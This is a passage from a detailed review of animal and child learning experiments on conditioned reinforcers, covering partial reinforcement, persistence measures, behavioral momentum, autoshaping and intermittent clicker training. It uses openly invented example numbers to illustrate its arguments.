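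The results also bear on a theory from around 1950. Dinsmoor, Keller, Schoenfeld and others suggested that a stimulus can become a conditioned reinforcer only if it is a discriminative stimulus, meaning a cue that signals when a response will be rewarded. Fort argued that the nondifferential light was not such a cue, because children who went to the tray after seeing it often found nothing there. Since it nonetheless seemed to work about as well as the reliable lights, the theory looked doubtful. However, even children in the 20 percent group received candy only after seeing the light, so it still gave them some information about when to go to the tray.

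Fort's thesis gives the results for each two-minute interval of the test, which lets readers examine durability as well as overall preference. The two groups with the largest preferences changed in opposite directions during the test.

| Preference for the training light, in presses | Minutes 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–8 | 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nondifferential, 20% | 17.2 | 17.2 | 15.8 | 7.8 | 5.7 |
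| Two-color differential, 60% | 8.7 | 11.6 | 14.5 | 13.9 | 14.1 |

The unreliable light may have been stronger, but it was apparently not more durable. Children trained with it began with about twice the other group's preference and ended with less than half of it. The number of unrewarded lights does not explain the difference, because both groups averaged 116.3 presses for the training light.

This is the reverse of what D'Amato and colleagues found in rats, where the advantage of the unreliable signal appeared late. But the comparison covers only two of the six groups, and their alternatives in the test differed, since one group had a new light to explore and the other had a light that had never come with candy. Fort found no significant change over time in the children's overall discrimination between the buttons, and no significant difference between groups in how it changed. The children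 could also leave before the ten minutes ended, so some of the change may be due to which children stayed.

### What were the children pressing for?

The children had reasons to press besides the light. They received a small charm for the training game, and Fort then told them that they could win another by staying and playing with the "right" button. Fort did not say which button was right, even when asked. Children who still did not start were told to play with the one they thought was right. A child might reasonably have guessed that this was the button with the candy light, and kept pressing it to win the charm. If so, the pressing would not be evidence that the light was rewarding in itself.

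The instructions in training also differed between groups. Fort told the children with nondifferential training that the light would come on and that they would sometimes get a candy, but left out "sometimes" for the continuous group. The missing candy in the test would therefore have contradicted only the continuous group's instructions. Rats have to discover a schedule from experience, so their results may not be comparable with the children's.

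The test was also not entirely free of the primary reinforcer, because some children had saved their candies and ate them while they played. Fort was more concerned that the children differed in how much they wanted candy, since an experimenter can make rats hungry but could hardly do the same to kindergartners without incurring "the wrath of parents and teachers". Possible remedies included letting each child choose the reward and matching the groups on how often the children pressed before training. Measuring that pressing rate in advance would require separate sessions for training and testing, which Fort thought would also measure persistence better.

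### Rarer rewards or more signals?

Fort gave every child 15 candies, so no group had more practice with the reward. But this meant that children in the 20 percent nondifferential group saw the light 75 times, while those in the 60 percent group saw it only 25 times. The 20 percent group may have preferred the light because they had seen it three times as often.

No choice of numbers removes this problem. If N is the number of times the signal appears, p is the pairing probability and R is the number of rewards, then

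R = pN.

An experimenter who lowers p must either raise N or lower R. If both groups had seen 75 lights, for example, the children trained at 20 percent would still have received 15 candies, but those trained at 60 percent would have received 45. Any difference between the groups could then be due to the extra candies, which might have made the light a stronger reinforcer for the 60 percent group or left those children tired of candy.

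Running the experiment twice, once with equal numbers of rewards and once with equal numbers of signals, would help. If subjects work longer for the rarely paired signal when rewards are equal, extra exposure to the signal could be responsible. If they also work longer for it when signals are equal, extra exposure cannot explain that second result, and they have done so despite receiving fewer rewards. A benefit of low pairing probability would explain both results, whereas a critic would need a different explanation for each.

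The 20 percent groups also pressed the button three times as often in training, which could have affected their preferences. The one-color differential groups provide a partial check, because children in them saw 15 lights and received 15 candies whether they pressed 25 or 75 times. Their preferences were almost identical, at +14.56 and +13.06. Extra practice at pressing therefore seems to have had little effect by itself, although the variation among children could easily hide a moderate one. If the advantage of the 20 percent nondifferential group was real, it more likely came from something about the lights, such as their number or unreliability.

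Earlier research does not settle how much the number of signal presentations matters. Fort cites studies by Bersh and by Hall from 1951 in which the number of pairings with the primary reinforcer made little or no difference to a conditioned reinforcer. Other studies had reported similarly weak effects of the amount of reward, the delay before it and the animal's drive. But these experiments had generally paired the signal with reward every time. Fort suspected that this made the conditioned reinforcer too weak for these variables to have much effect, and proposed repeating the experiments with intermittent pairing. Extra presentations could also have different effects depending on whether a reward follows them. The children trained at 20 percent saw the light 60 times without candy, compared with 10 times for those trained at 60 percent, and research on the number of rewarded pairings does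 not show what effect the extra unrewarded presentations would have.

### The attraction of something new

Many of these tests offered a choice between the old signal and something unfamiliar, so novelty could have distorted the results. The continuous group in Fort's experiment pressed more for the new light than for the one that had come before every candy, which suggests that novelty attracted them. Fort compared this with a 1958 experiment in which Miles found that kittens preferred a chance to explore over a dish that had always been associated with food.

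In the experiments by D'Amato and colleagues and by Klein, every group chose between the old box and a new one. If all the rats found the new box equally attractive, its novelty would lower every group's preference for the old box without favoring one schedule. But the schedule could change how rats respond to novelty. A rat that has always found food in one place has good reason to look elsewhere when the food disappears, while a rat used to sometimes finding it empty may not yet have noticed the change. The first rat would then visit the new box more often, perhaps because it is searching for food and not because the old box has lost more of its value as a reinforcer.

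Novelty could also have delayed the difference between groups in the experiment by D'Amato and colleagues. The unfamiliar box might have attracted both groups strongly at first, hiding a difference in how much they valued the old box until the new one became familiar. In that case, intermittent pairing could have made the old box a stronger reinforcer from the start, and the late difference would not be evidence of durability.

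Novelty is a less certain explanation for the children in the continuous group. They pressed about 17 times for the new light and 10 times for the training light in the first two minutes, and almost exactly as often for each in the last two. By then the average child had produced the new light more than 80 times, so its novelty should have worn off. The children may instead have decided that the candy light was no longer the "right" one and settled on the other button in the hope of a charm. Their preference for the new light was not statistically significant, so it may also have been due to chance.

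After two-color training, neither light is new in the test, but one has always meant no candy. On average, the two-color groups preferred the light paired with candy by 46.4 presses, compared with 13.8 for the one-color groups. Fort suggested that the novelty of the second light had reduced the one-color groups' preference. The gap would also appear if the two-color groups were avoiding the no-candy light. If avoidance were the main influence, it might be strongest in the children who had seen that light 60 times, but they had a smaller preference than those who had seen it only 10 times.

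A better comparison would train each animal with both an unreliable signal and a reliable one, then let it choose between them. Neither signal would be new, and a general habit of persisting without reward would not favor either. An experiment published in 1964 did this with rats.

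## Is a rarely paired signal more valuable than a reliable one?

In that experiment, reported in *Secondary reinforcement strength and primary reinforcement schedule*, H. L. Armus and colleagues trained each of 27 rats with two stimuli. They paired one with continuous reinforcement, in which every response earned food, and the other with an FR 5 schedule, in which only every fifth response did. They then stopped the food and compared how much the rats responded for each stimulus. The rats preferred the one paired with continuous reinforcement. Logan (2000) lists this result in an index of conditioning research in *Basic Laws of Learning*.

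The rats preferred the continuous stimulus whether the two schedules were matched for number of responses or for amount of food. When responses are equal, the continuous stimulus comes with five times as much food, which might explain the preference. When food is equal, a rat has to make five times as many responses on FR 5, so any benefit of extra practice would have favored the FR 5 stimulus.

An FR 5 stimulus can appear after every response or only with the food, and it is unclear from Logan's entry which arrangement Armus and colleagues used. If the stimulus appeared after every response, it was paired with food only 20 percent of the time, and the rats valued it less than a reliable signal. If it appeared only with the food, both signals were reliable, and the rats' lower valuation of the FR 5 stimulus would count against the prediction, drawn from Egger and Miller's idea about information,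 that a signal is worth more when few responses produce food.

### Value and durability

The 1964 result mainly concerns the signals' value, meaning their strength as reinforcers when the test begins. A signal with less value could still be more durable.

Suppose that on the first day without food, a rat presses 12 times a minute for a reliable signal and 8 times a minute for an unreliable one. Its pressing then falls by 30 percent each day for the reliable signal and by 10 percent each day for the unreliable one.

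| Presses per minute | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable signal | 12.0 | 8.4 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| Unreliable signal | 8.0 | 7.2 | 6.5 | 5.8 |

An experimenter who stopped after two days would conclude that the reliable signal was better, and one who tested only on the fourth day would conclude the opposite. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the pattern that would make the analogy with the PREE hold. The unreliable signal can start out less valuable, as long as it loses value slowly enough to overtake the reliable one, or at least to keep a larger share of its initial value.

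Such a crossover is easier to obtain in a choice test, because the preferred signal appears more often without food and should lose value faster. If a preference for the reliable signal lasts through a long test, it is therefore fairly strong evidence that the signal is not especially fragile, and much weaker evidence if the test is short.

### When one animal has learned both signals

Three years earlier, Armus and Garlich had used separate groups and found the opposite. Their rats worked more for the signal after 20 percent reward than after continuous reward. The experiments may have differed in several ways, but giving each rat both reward histories could alone reverse the result.

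An animal trained on an intermittent schedule learns about the signal, but it also learns that effort often goes unrewarded and that continuing eventually brings a reward. When an experimenter compares separate groups, only the intermittent group has learned this about effort, whereas a rat trained on both schedules brings the same experience of unrewarded work to both signals.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the number of times a rat presses for a signal equals the signal's value multiplied by the rat's general readiness to work without a primary reward.

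| Comparison | Signal | Value | Readiness | Presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | Continuous | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Separate groups | Intermittent | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Same rat | Continuous | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Same rat | Intermittent | 6 | 2 | 12 |

The continuously paired signal has the same higher value throughout, yet the intermittent group presses more. Only comparing both signals within the same rat ranks them correctly. Choice tests with separate groups reduce this problem but do not remove it, because a rat's schedule can also affect how soon it tries the alternative.

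Comparing signals within one animal has its own weakness, because each signal may affect the value of the other. A rat may value the FR 5 signal less if it also knows one that came with food for every response. The 1964 experiment therefore measured relative value, and an intermittent signal that did poorly in it could still be an effective reinforcer alone.

Other experiments in Logan's index found no effect of the schedule. In 1962, Armus and colleagues presented a cue after every response on an FR 6 schedule, so that food followed about 17 percent of the cues. It worked as well as a cue trained with continuous reinforcement. A 1956 experiment found that a stimulus became a conditioned reinforcer after differential training regardless of the schedule. Rarer reward had therefore not shown a dependable advantage even before Armus and colleagues gave each rat both histories.

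In *Effects in extinction, with and without free choice, of degree of experience*, Divak and Elliott (1967) came closer to measuring value and durability separately. They trained rats on both arms of a T-maze, one with food on every run and the other with food on only some runs. After the food stopped, rats with a free choice strongly preferred the arm that had always held food. Extra training beforehand did not weaken this preference.

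In a third group, each rat could run to only one of the two arms during extinction, and extinction took as long for the continuous arm as for the intermittent one. The reliable arm was thus more valuable when the rats could compare the two, but there was no difference in durability when they had no choice. This result is weak evidence that durability was exactly equal, since a small experiment can miss a real effect. It still fits poorly with the hypothesis that unreliable signals last longer, because if the PREE had applied to these stimuli in the usual way, the rats confined to the intermittent arm should have kept running longer.

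### The PREE within one animal

The same change of design also affects the PREE. The evidence for ordinary responses came mostly from separate groups, and the effect often fails to appear when the same animals experience both schedules. In 1965, Pavlik and Carlton reported a reversal, in which continuously rewarded responses persisted longer than intermittently rewarded ones. Crawford, Steirn and Pavlik (1985), in *Within- and Between-Subjects Partial Reinforcement Effects with an Autoshaped Response*, describe this reversal as common in within-subject comparisons. It occurs both when animals can respond at any time and when they get one opportunity per trial.

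*The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis* gives a similar account of the wider literature. It reports that early demonstrations of the PREE mostly compared separate groups, while most laboratory studies within subjects have found that partial reinforcement impairs performance. It names one exception, the third experiment in a 2005 paper by Nevin and Grace. It also cites field research that found impairment, such as a study by Yukl and colleagues in which tree planters were less productive when rewarded only part of the time. The planters were still being rewarded, however, so their productivity does not show how long they would have continued without pay.

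The simple learning rule that fails for Humphreys's groups predicts the right order here, because under that rule the continuously rewarded association stays stronger throughout extinction. A plausible explanation for the difference between designs is that frequent reward strengthens the particular association, while intermittent reward makes the animal slower to give up in general. The second effect may outweigh the first when groups are compared, but within one animal it applies to both associations and mostly cancels out.

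Experiments that pair a signal with an event the animal cannot control should be more relevant to conditioned reinforcers than experiments on running or pressing. Crawford and colleagues, who worked with Japanese quail, noted that both the usual PREE and its reversal had been hard to obtain in classical conditioning. In *Partial reinforcement effects in Pavlovian (CER) conditioning* (1977), a study from Virginia Tech, rats learned about two signals that interrupted their bar-pressing, as the shock signal did in Hilton's experiment. The design combined pairing probabilities of 100 and 50 percent to allow comparisons both within and between rats. Within rats, the interruption lasted significantly longer for the signal with the 100 percent history. Between rats, the difference was in the same direction but was not significant. Hilton had found the usual PREE with separate groups, so the procedure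 does not guarantee a result in either direction.

Reversals like these also raise the possibility that value and durability are not separate. In *Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect*, Nevin and Grace (2000) compared behavior to a moving body, with response rate corresponding to its speed and resistance to change corresponding to its mass. They proposed that preference and resistance to change measure the same underlying quantity, much as pushing a body and weighing it are both ways to find its mass. If so, an animal should persist longest in the presence of the signals it prefers, and the crossover in the invented example should not normally occur.

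Some of the support comes from work like a 1990 experiment by Nevin and colleagues, described in *Persistence and resistance to extinction in the domestic dog* (Hall, 2017). Animals earned food on the same schedule during each of two signals, but one signal also came with extra food, and behavior during that signal resisted disruption better. However, those signals were present while the animals worked. A buzzer that an animal produces by working has a different role, and a history of frequent food might make behavior persist during a signal without making the signal a longer-lasting reward.

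### Choosing between signals while the food continues

An experimenter can measure only a signal's value by continuing to deliver food during the test. The signals then keep their power, which leaves time to collect thousands of choices from each animal. Richard Herrnstein used this approach with pigeons in 1964, in a procedure called a concurrent chain. Two keys were available at once, and pecking either one occasionally produced a new stimulus, during which the bird could earn food. The first pecks never produced food directly, so their rate showed how much the bird would do to reach each stimulus.

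Herrnstein found that the birds divided their first pecks in roughly the same proportion as the food rates in the two stimuli. If B₁ and B₂ are the rates of pecking for the two stimuli, and r₁ and r₂ are the rates of food in their presence, then

B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = r₁ / (r₁ + r₂).

If one stimulus brings food four times a minute and the other once a minute, the bird makes about 80 percent of its first pecks for the richer one. This fits Kelleher and Gollub's conclusion that a conditioned reinforcer is more effective when food is more frequent in its presence. The same relation suggests that the bird should prefer a reliable signal to an unreliable one. If two signals last equally long, and food always follows one but follows the other only half the time, the reliable signal brings food at twice the rate, so the bird should make about two-thirds of its pecks for it.

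These pecks eventually lead to food, so the bird may be working for that food and not for the signal along the way. The procedure is therefore better evidence of the value of reaching a situation than of the reinforcing power of the signal alone.

Ten years later, Kendall's *Preference for intermittent reinforcement* (1974) reported a result that seemed to contradict the two-to-one prediction. A single peck on one key turned it white, and food always arrived 15 seconds later. A single peck on the other key lit it with one of two colors, and after the same 15 seconds the bird received either food or a timeout, each lasting three seconds. For the main group, one color meant that food was coming and the other meant a timeout. These birds pecked the key that sometimes led to a timeout more often than the key that always led to food.

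In a control group, the colors on the second key bore no relation to the outcome, and these birds more often pecked the key that always brought food. The food was arranged in the same way for the main group, but for those birds each color on the second key perfectly predicted the outcome. Kendall's result is therefore evidence for the value of reliable signals, even though the main group chose the less reliable source of food. It resembles the case for differential training, in which a signal identifies the few responses that have been reinforced.

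A standard model of reinforcement learning helps to show why the preference is surprising. As Cesarano (2026), in *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, explains, the appearance of a signal such as a token or a word of praise can itself reinforce behavior by raising the learner's expectation of reward. If V is the expected reward at each moment, and delays are ignored, the size of this effect is

δ = V(after the signal appears) − V(just before).

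Let food be worth 1, and suppose it comes half the time on the intermittent key. A bird that has pecked the reliable key already expects food, so the white light changes nothing and δ is 0. A bird that has pecked the other key expects 0.5. The color that means food raises this to 1, so δ is +0.5, while the timeout color lowers it to 0, so δ is −0.5. Good and bad news are equally common and cancel out. In this model, the bird has no reason to prefer the intermittent key unless good news affects it more than bad news does. That could happen if, for example, the bird watches the color that means food and turns away from the one that means a timeout.

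In a second experiment, Kendall made the first pecks take effect at unpredictable intervals, and the birds again generally pecked more for the intermittent key when the colors predicted the outcome. But the result seemed to depend on the length of the delay, how often the better key produced a reward, and the birds' earlier experience.

Fantino and colleagues (1979), in *Percentage reinforcement and choice*, doubted that the preference was general. They gave pigeons identical schedules in the choice phase. One choice led to a schedule that always ended in food, and the other led to the same schedule with food only some of the time. They made this comparison in two ways, then in a third condition replaced the unrewarded outcome with a leaner schedule of food. In every case the birds preferred the side that gave food at the higher rate, as Herrnstein's results would suggest.

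A further manipulation pointed to an accidental feature of Kendall's apparatus. Both keys were dark while the birds chose, and the key a bird had not chosen was also dark while it waited for the outcome. The dark intermittent key may therefore have had the better history of pairing with food. It was present while birds waited after choosing the reliable key, and those waits always ended in food, whereas the dark reliable key was present during waits that only sometimes did. Pigeons tend to peck at things that precede food, so this history could have drawn them to the intermittent key. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the same pairings occurred in Kendall's control group, and those birds chose the reliable key. Still, the preference Kendall found depended on informative signals and perhaps also on unlit keys, so it does not support the idea that unreliable signals are worth more.

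### Clicks without treats

Many clicker trainers give a treat after every click, but others give one after only some clicks. Peiris and Rosales-Ruiz (2022) explain in *Some detrimental effects of conditioned reinforcement on the maintenance of dog behavior* that trainers who skip some treats appeal to classical conditioning and the PREE to argue that the click can stand in for food and that intermittent pairing will do no harm. Their opponents warn that the click will become an unreliable predictor of food.

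Much of the research on this dispute comes from the University of North Texas. *Past research*, a list of projects by the university's animal-training research group, ORCA, includes a 2007 master's thesis in which Pamela L. Wennmacher compared giving dogs food after every click with giving it after only some clicks. The 2022 paper appears to be the published version. Two dogs alternated between these conditions. This reversal design lets each dog serve as its own control, because an effect of the clicks should appear and disappear as the conditions change.

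When some clicks came without food, the dogs performed the trained behavior less regularly and less accurately, and its form changed. They also refused more often and showed more unwanted behavior. Peiris and Rosales-Ruiz attributed these problems to the click's role as a cue. A click rewards what the dog has just done, but it also signals that a treat is ready and that the dog can stop and collect it. When only some clicks lead to a treat, the dog has to find out each time whether to stop or carry on, and either mistake interrupts the work.

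Less food per response could have produced some of the same harm. A trainer who clicks every correct response but feeds the dog after only half the clicks also halves the food per response. The design of another North Texas study avoids this problem. According to Karen Pryor's *Science Speaks Volumes*, Kathryn Kalafut and colleagues first gave three dogs a click and a treat after every second correct response. They then clicked after every correct response but still gave a treat only after every second one. This doubled the number of clicks while keeping the food per response the same, so any deterioration would have to come from the added clicks. The study was still in progress when the researchers presented it, but they noted that two earlier studies from the group had found that the ratio of clicks to treats affected both the form and the frequency of dogs' behavior.

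The 2022 experiment used only two dogs, so it cannot establish how general the harm is. It also tested maintenance, since the dogs kept getting treats in both conditions. A trainer who wanted the click to work for as long as possible after the last treat could accept some untidy behavior during training. But the experiment shows that the harm can be considerable, and it gives trainers no reason to expect an unreliable click to work better while they are still using food.

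### Does uncertainty make a signal more attractive?

Animals do favor uncertain signals in one respect. In autoshaping, a lever slides into a rat's cage for a few seconds and food then drops into a dish, whatever the rat has done. Some rats nonetheless go to the lever and sniff, press or bite it, which psychologists call sign-tracking. Others, called goal-trackers, go to the dish and wait. In work published in 2013 and 2014, Patrick Anselme, Mike Robinson, Kent Berridge and colleagues studied how uncertainty about the food affects rats' attraction to the lever.

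*Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (Heck, Quertemont and Anselme, 2026) reviews these and later experiments. Animals typically approach and handle the lever more, and more persistently, when food follows a random half of its appearances than when food follows every one. The review describes this effect as robust and well documented in several species. Sign-trackers also release more dopamine during training with uncertain food. Human attention shows a related pattern in some visual search tasks, where a colored shape that is irrelevant to the search signals how much the participant can win. Shapes that signal more uncertain rewards draw more attention, even though looking at them slows the search.

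This may not show that unreliable pairing increases a signal's value, even though sign-tracking rats seem to treat the lever itself as desirable. When animals can choose between certain and uncertain rewards, they almost never prefer the uncertain ones, according to Heck and colleagues. Kendall's pigeons are less of an exception than they seem, because the colored lights removed the uncertainty soon after each choice. Animals also visit the dish less often when food is uncertain. Heck and colleagues suggest that uncertainty may be an unpleasant difficulty that makes the animal work harder. It may also prompt a search for better information, as when a dog sniffs around for a ball its owner only pretended to throw.

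A runway experiment with 22 rats, summarized on the website Behaviorist Book Club, distinguishes how vigorously rats run from how eager they are for the reward. Each rat found food on every run when the alley was white and on only some runs when it was black. By the end of training, the rats started sooner and ran faster in the black alley, but they were slower to enter its goal. Rats tend to like dark places, which might have made them faster in the black alley but would not explain their hesitation at the goal. An experimenter who had measured only running speed might have concluded that the rats valued the less reliable alley more.

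Uncertainty is also different from rarity. A common measure of uncertainty is the variance of the outcome, p(1 − p), where p is the probability that food follows the signal. The variance is 0 when food always comes, 0.25 when it comes half the time, and 0.09 when it comes 10 percent of the time. If attraction rises with uncertainty, a signal should be most attractive when food follows it about half the time, and less attractive at the 10 percent that Zimmerman used. An explanation based on uncertainty would then support intermittent pairing, but not the idea that rarer pairing is always better.

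The attraction did outlast the uncertainty. In the 2014 work, rats went through periods of high, moderate and low uncertainty in different orders. Those that began with high uncertainty kept responding more vigorously to the cues later, however predictable the food had recently become. The same amount of uncertainty apparently has a more lasting effect when it comes at the beginning.

Food was still arriving in those later periods, though, so the finding covers what remains after uncertainty ends but not after food ends. The link to extinction is indirect. Heck and colleagues report that sign-trackers keep approaching a cue after its food has stopped, while goal-trackers adjust more readily, and that uncertainty can shift a substantial proportion of animals toward sign-tracking when the cue is a lever. Uncertain pairing might therefore make animals stay with a signal for longer, even if they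 would choose a certain reward over an uncertain one.

In a study of pigeons, birds trained with uncertain food pecked a cue much more than birds trained with predictable food, and they kept pecking more after the experimenters replaced the cue with a new one. The new cue had not been paired with food before, so at least some of the effect had to come from a change in the birds rather than from the signal.

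## Does the answer change with how persistence is counted?

In most of the experiments described so far, a signal "lasted longer" if animals responded more for it before the test ended. Researchers have used at least three other measures, and the choice of measure can change which signal lasted longer in the same data.

Suppose rats press 40 times for signal A in their first session without food, and the number of presses halves in each later session. For signal B, they press 60 times in the first session, but the number falls to 40 percent of the previous session's in each later one.

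| Session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal A | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 80 |
| Signal B | 60 | 24 | 9.6 | 3.8 | 1.5 | 100 |

B is more persistent by total responses, but A is more persistent by proportional decline, because it loses half its presses each session and B loses 60 percent. A third measure is the time until responding falls below some criterion, and the result depends on the criterion. A falls below 22 presses in session 2 and B in session 3, but B falls below 4 presses before A does.

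The fourth measure is the number of expected rewards that fail to arrive. Suppose food followed signal A every time in training but followed signal B only a fifth of the time, and every press in the test produces the signal. The 80 presses for A then represent 80 missing rewards and the 100 presses for B represent 20, so A lasts four times as long on this measure.

Davidson and Walker (1970), in *Resistance to extinction as a function of acquisition and extinction schedules*, compared several measures in 30 rats that had pressed a bar for water, either on continuous reinforcement or on a 45-second fixed-interval schedule. For each rat, they recorded the number of presses, the time and the rate of pressing until it had gone 15 minutes without a press. They concluded that the choice of measure would affect many conclusions about extinction.

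### Decline from the starting rate

A total reflects both strength and durability. B's total is higher only because B starts higher, and dividing each session's rate by the starting rate removes this advantage. Nevin and Grace also take the logarithm of the result, so that equal proportional losses, such as a fall from 100 presses to 50 and a fall from 50 to 25, count equally. On this scale A loses 0.30 per session and B loses 0.40, so A is more resistant to change.

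Behavioral momentum theory, which likens response rate to speed and resistance to change to mass, relies on this measure. In a 1974 experiment, Nevin trained pigeons with two alternating stimuli, one bringing food about 60 times an hour and the other 20 times. He then disrupted their pecking by giving free food between the stimuli. Pecking fell as the free food increased, and the decline was about 50 percent steeper during the leaner stimulus. Similar experiments with two intermittent schedules gave the same result when Nevin and others stopped the food altogether.

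Animals on intermittent schedules often respond faster before the food stops, so counting their total responses afterward tends to make them look more persistent. Measuring the decline as a proportion of the earlier response rate adjusts for this difference. In 1988 Nevin applied the proportional measure to published experiments on the partial reinforcement extinction effect (PREE), in which responding lasts longer after intermittent reward. He found that after long training, responding could decline more slowly if reward had been richer, which is the opposite of the usual effect.

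This did not make the PREE disappear. In 2000 Nevin and Grace still called it a major exception to their theory. They suggested that frequent reward has two opposing effects. It gives behavior more mass, but it also makes the end of reward a bigger change in the animal's situation, so generalization decrement is greater. If B₀ is the response rate before extinction, Bₜ the rate after a time t without food, and r the earlier number of rewards per hour, their equation is

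log(Bₜ / B₀) = −t(c + dr) / rᵃ.

The term c is the effect of breaking the link between response and reward, dr is the effect of the changed situation, and rᵃ is the mass. Nevin and Grace set c at 1 and estimated a at 0.35 and d at 0.001 from experiments with pigeons. The equation then gives these speeds of decline, in arbitrary units:

| Rewards per hour in training | Speed of decline |
|---|---|
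| 20 | 0.36 |
| 60 | 0.25 |
| 500 | 0.17 |
| 4,000 | 0.27 |

Pigeons on continuous reinforcement have sometimes earned more than 4,000 rewards an hour, not counting eating time. The equation predicts that cutting that rate to 500 would make their pecking more persistent, as in the PREE, while cutting 60 to 20 would make it less persistent. If so, less frequent reward increases persistence only when the initial rate is very high. But Nevin and Grace estimated the equation's constants from just nine measurements at two reward rates, 15 and 60 an hour, so its predictions for 500 and 4,000 go far beyond the data. They also acknowledged that the equation cannot be entirely right, since the effect of the changed situation should wear off as extinction continues.

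### Counting the rewards that fail to come

In a 2006 experiment by Shull and Grimes, rats earned food on schedules that delivered it every 15 seconds to 16 minutes on average. When the food stopped, responding fell faster, relative to its starting rate, after the richer schedules. This resembles the partial reinforcement extinction effect (PREE). But in an hour of extinction, a rat used to food every 15 seconds misses 240 expected rewards, while a rat used to food every 16 minutes misses fewer than four. When Shull and Grimes measured extinction in omitted rewards instead of time, responding was more persistent after the richer schedules.

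An experiment with pigeons tested pairing probability more directly. In *Partial reinforcement in autoshaping with pigeons*, Gibbon, Farrell and colleagues (1980) lit a key green for ten seconds and followed the light with food 10, 33, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the time. As in other autoshaping experiments, the birds came to peck the lit key. The researchers combined these five probabilities with five average gaps between lights, from 15 to 250 seconds, to make 25 groups.

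The researchers then stopped the food for ten sessions. Each session lasted until 25 rewards would have come, which took 25 lights for the birds trained at 100 percent and about 250 for those trained at 10 percent. To allow for different starting rates, they divided each bird's pecking rate by its rate at the end of training.

Over the first 250 lights, birds trained with rarer food pecked more, though with the longest gaps between lights this was mainly true of the 10 percent groups. But when the researchers compared the groups session by session, so that each had missed the same number of expected rewards, pecking declined at about the same speed whatever the probability of food. The PREE disappeared, though it did not reverse as it had in the rat experiment. Similarly, early in training, birds with rarer food needed more lights before they started pecking, but not reliably more rewards.

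The choice of count affects the comparison, because a signal paired with reward 10 percent of the time has to last for ten times as many presentations as a reliable one to match it in omitted rewards. The right measure depends on the question. A dog trainer who has run out of treats cares how many more clicks will work, so the trainer should count presentations. A theorist who asks whether rare pairing makes an association harder to undo has good reason to count omitted rewards. The pigeon results suggest that a rarely paired signal can keep its effect for more presentations without being any harder to undo per omitted reward.

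The pigeons, however, were pecking at a signal rather than working to produce one. Behavioral momentum researchers have used a different procedure to study signals that animals work for.

### Signals that change the rate of work but not its persistence

Thrailkill (2013) describes the procedure in *Token reinforcement and resistance to change*. Periods in which a pigeon's pecks on one key sometimes produce food alternate with periods in which they never do, and nothing in the cage normally distinguishes the two. Pecking a second key, called an observing response, briefly turns on a color that shows which period is in effect. This response never produces food or changes when food is available, so the food cannot reward it directly.

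*The Resistance to Change of Observing* (Shahan, Magee and Dobberstein, 2003) reported an early experiment with the procedure, in which observing was both more frequent and harder to disrupt in a richer setting. But the signal for food may also be worth more in such a setting, so either the food or the signal could have been responsible. To separate them, Shahan and Podlesnik (2005) gave pigeons two settings with the same food schedule but different schedules for the colors that served as signals. Observing produced the colors about every 15 seconds in one setting and every 60 seconds in the other. The birds observed more when the colors came more often. But when the researchers fed them before the session or stopped the food, observing was no more resistant to change in one setting than in the other.

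Shahan and Podlesnik followed this in 2008 with three experiments in which they changed the value of the signal for food:

- In the first, they added free food to one setting at times unrelated to the signal. This raised the overall rate of food but made the signal less informative. The birds observed less in this setting, yet their observing was more resistant to change.
- In the second, they made food periods rarer in one setting. A signal that a food period had begun was then better news, and the birds observed more. But their observing was less resistant to change than in the setting with more food.
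- In the third, the settings had equal rates of food and signals of different value. Resistance to change did not differ.

The signal's value therefore affected how much the birds worked, while resistance to change followed the rate of primary reinforcement. Hayashi (2009), in *Conditioned Reinforcing Value of the Sample Stimulus and Resistance to Change*, reported a similar result for pigeons that had to remember a stimulus and pick its match after a delay. The stimulus's value as a conditioned reinforcer was unrelated to how well their performance resisted disruption, but the rate of food delivery had some effect.

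In 2010 Shahan proposed that conditioned reinforcers may not strengthen behavior at all. On this view, a signal acts as a signpost, and an animal works to produce it because it helps the animal find food, without finding the signal itself rewarding. A rat would press for Zimmerman's buzzer because the buzzer used to signal water, and the buzzer's "durability" would be the time the rat took to discover that it no longer did.

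An earlier experiment by Schuster (1969) fits this account. Pigeons could choose between two situations in which a blue light and a buzzer accompanied food. In one, pecking also produced the light and buzzer many extra times without food. If the light and buzzer were rewarding in themselves, the extra presentations should have made that situation more attractive, but the pigeons preferred the other one. Signals without food don't help an animal find it. They also lower the pairing probability, so the result is another reason to doubt that unreliable signals are more valuable.

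### Evidence that signals are more than signposts

The observing experiments may have been unable to detect a strengthening effect. According to momentum theory, resistance to change depends on what the animal has learned about the setting as a whole. The setting was associated directly with food but only indirectly with the signal's value, which came from the signal's own association with food. Thrailkill notes that Shahan and Podlesnik themselves suggested such an indirect association might be too weak to measure in this way. The food in the same setting could also have hidden any strengthening effect.

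In a 1981 experiment by Nevin, Mandell and Yarensky, pigeons responded during one stimulus to produce a second, during which they could earn food. Responding during the first stimulus was more resistant to change when it led to longer access to food. But as in Herrnstein's concurrent chains, the birds may have been working for the food rather than for the second stimulus.

Thrailkill tried to avoid both problems by having nine pigeons earn tokens, which appeared as small boxes on a touchscreen. The birds earned tokens at a higher rate under one key color than under another, and got food only in a separate period when they exchanged the tokens. Feeding the birds before a session disrupted their work slightly less under the color with more tokens. Thrailkill called this weak support for the idea that conditioned reinforcers strengthen behavior. The support was very weak, because the relation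 between token rate and resistance to change disappeared when Thrailkill left out one bird with extreme results. The birds also spent much of their time pecking at tokens they had already earned.

Resistance to change may also be a poor test of whether something is a reinforcer. In *Contrasting effects of reinforcer rate and magnitude on differential resistance to change*, Costa, da Silva and colleagues (2025) had people earn money or snacks in a computer task, then made the required response more effortful. In two experiments, larger rewards did not make responding more resistant to change. Money and snacks are still reinforcers, so a similar failure with a colored light would not settle whether the light is a reinforcer or only a signpost.

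The signpost account is particularly hard to reconcile with animals working for a signal when they no longer want what it leads to, because the signal should lose its appeal along with the food. *On the origin of the reward function*, a 2025 review, cites an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues in which rats still chose a signal after the food it had accompanied lost its value. The review explains this with "cached value", a stored estimate of worth that the signal acquires during pairing and that then counts as a reward in later decisions. A cached value could survive a change in the food because the animal does not recalculate it each time.

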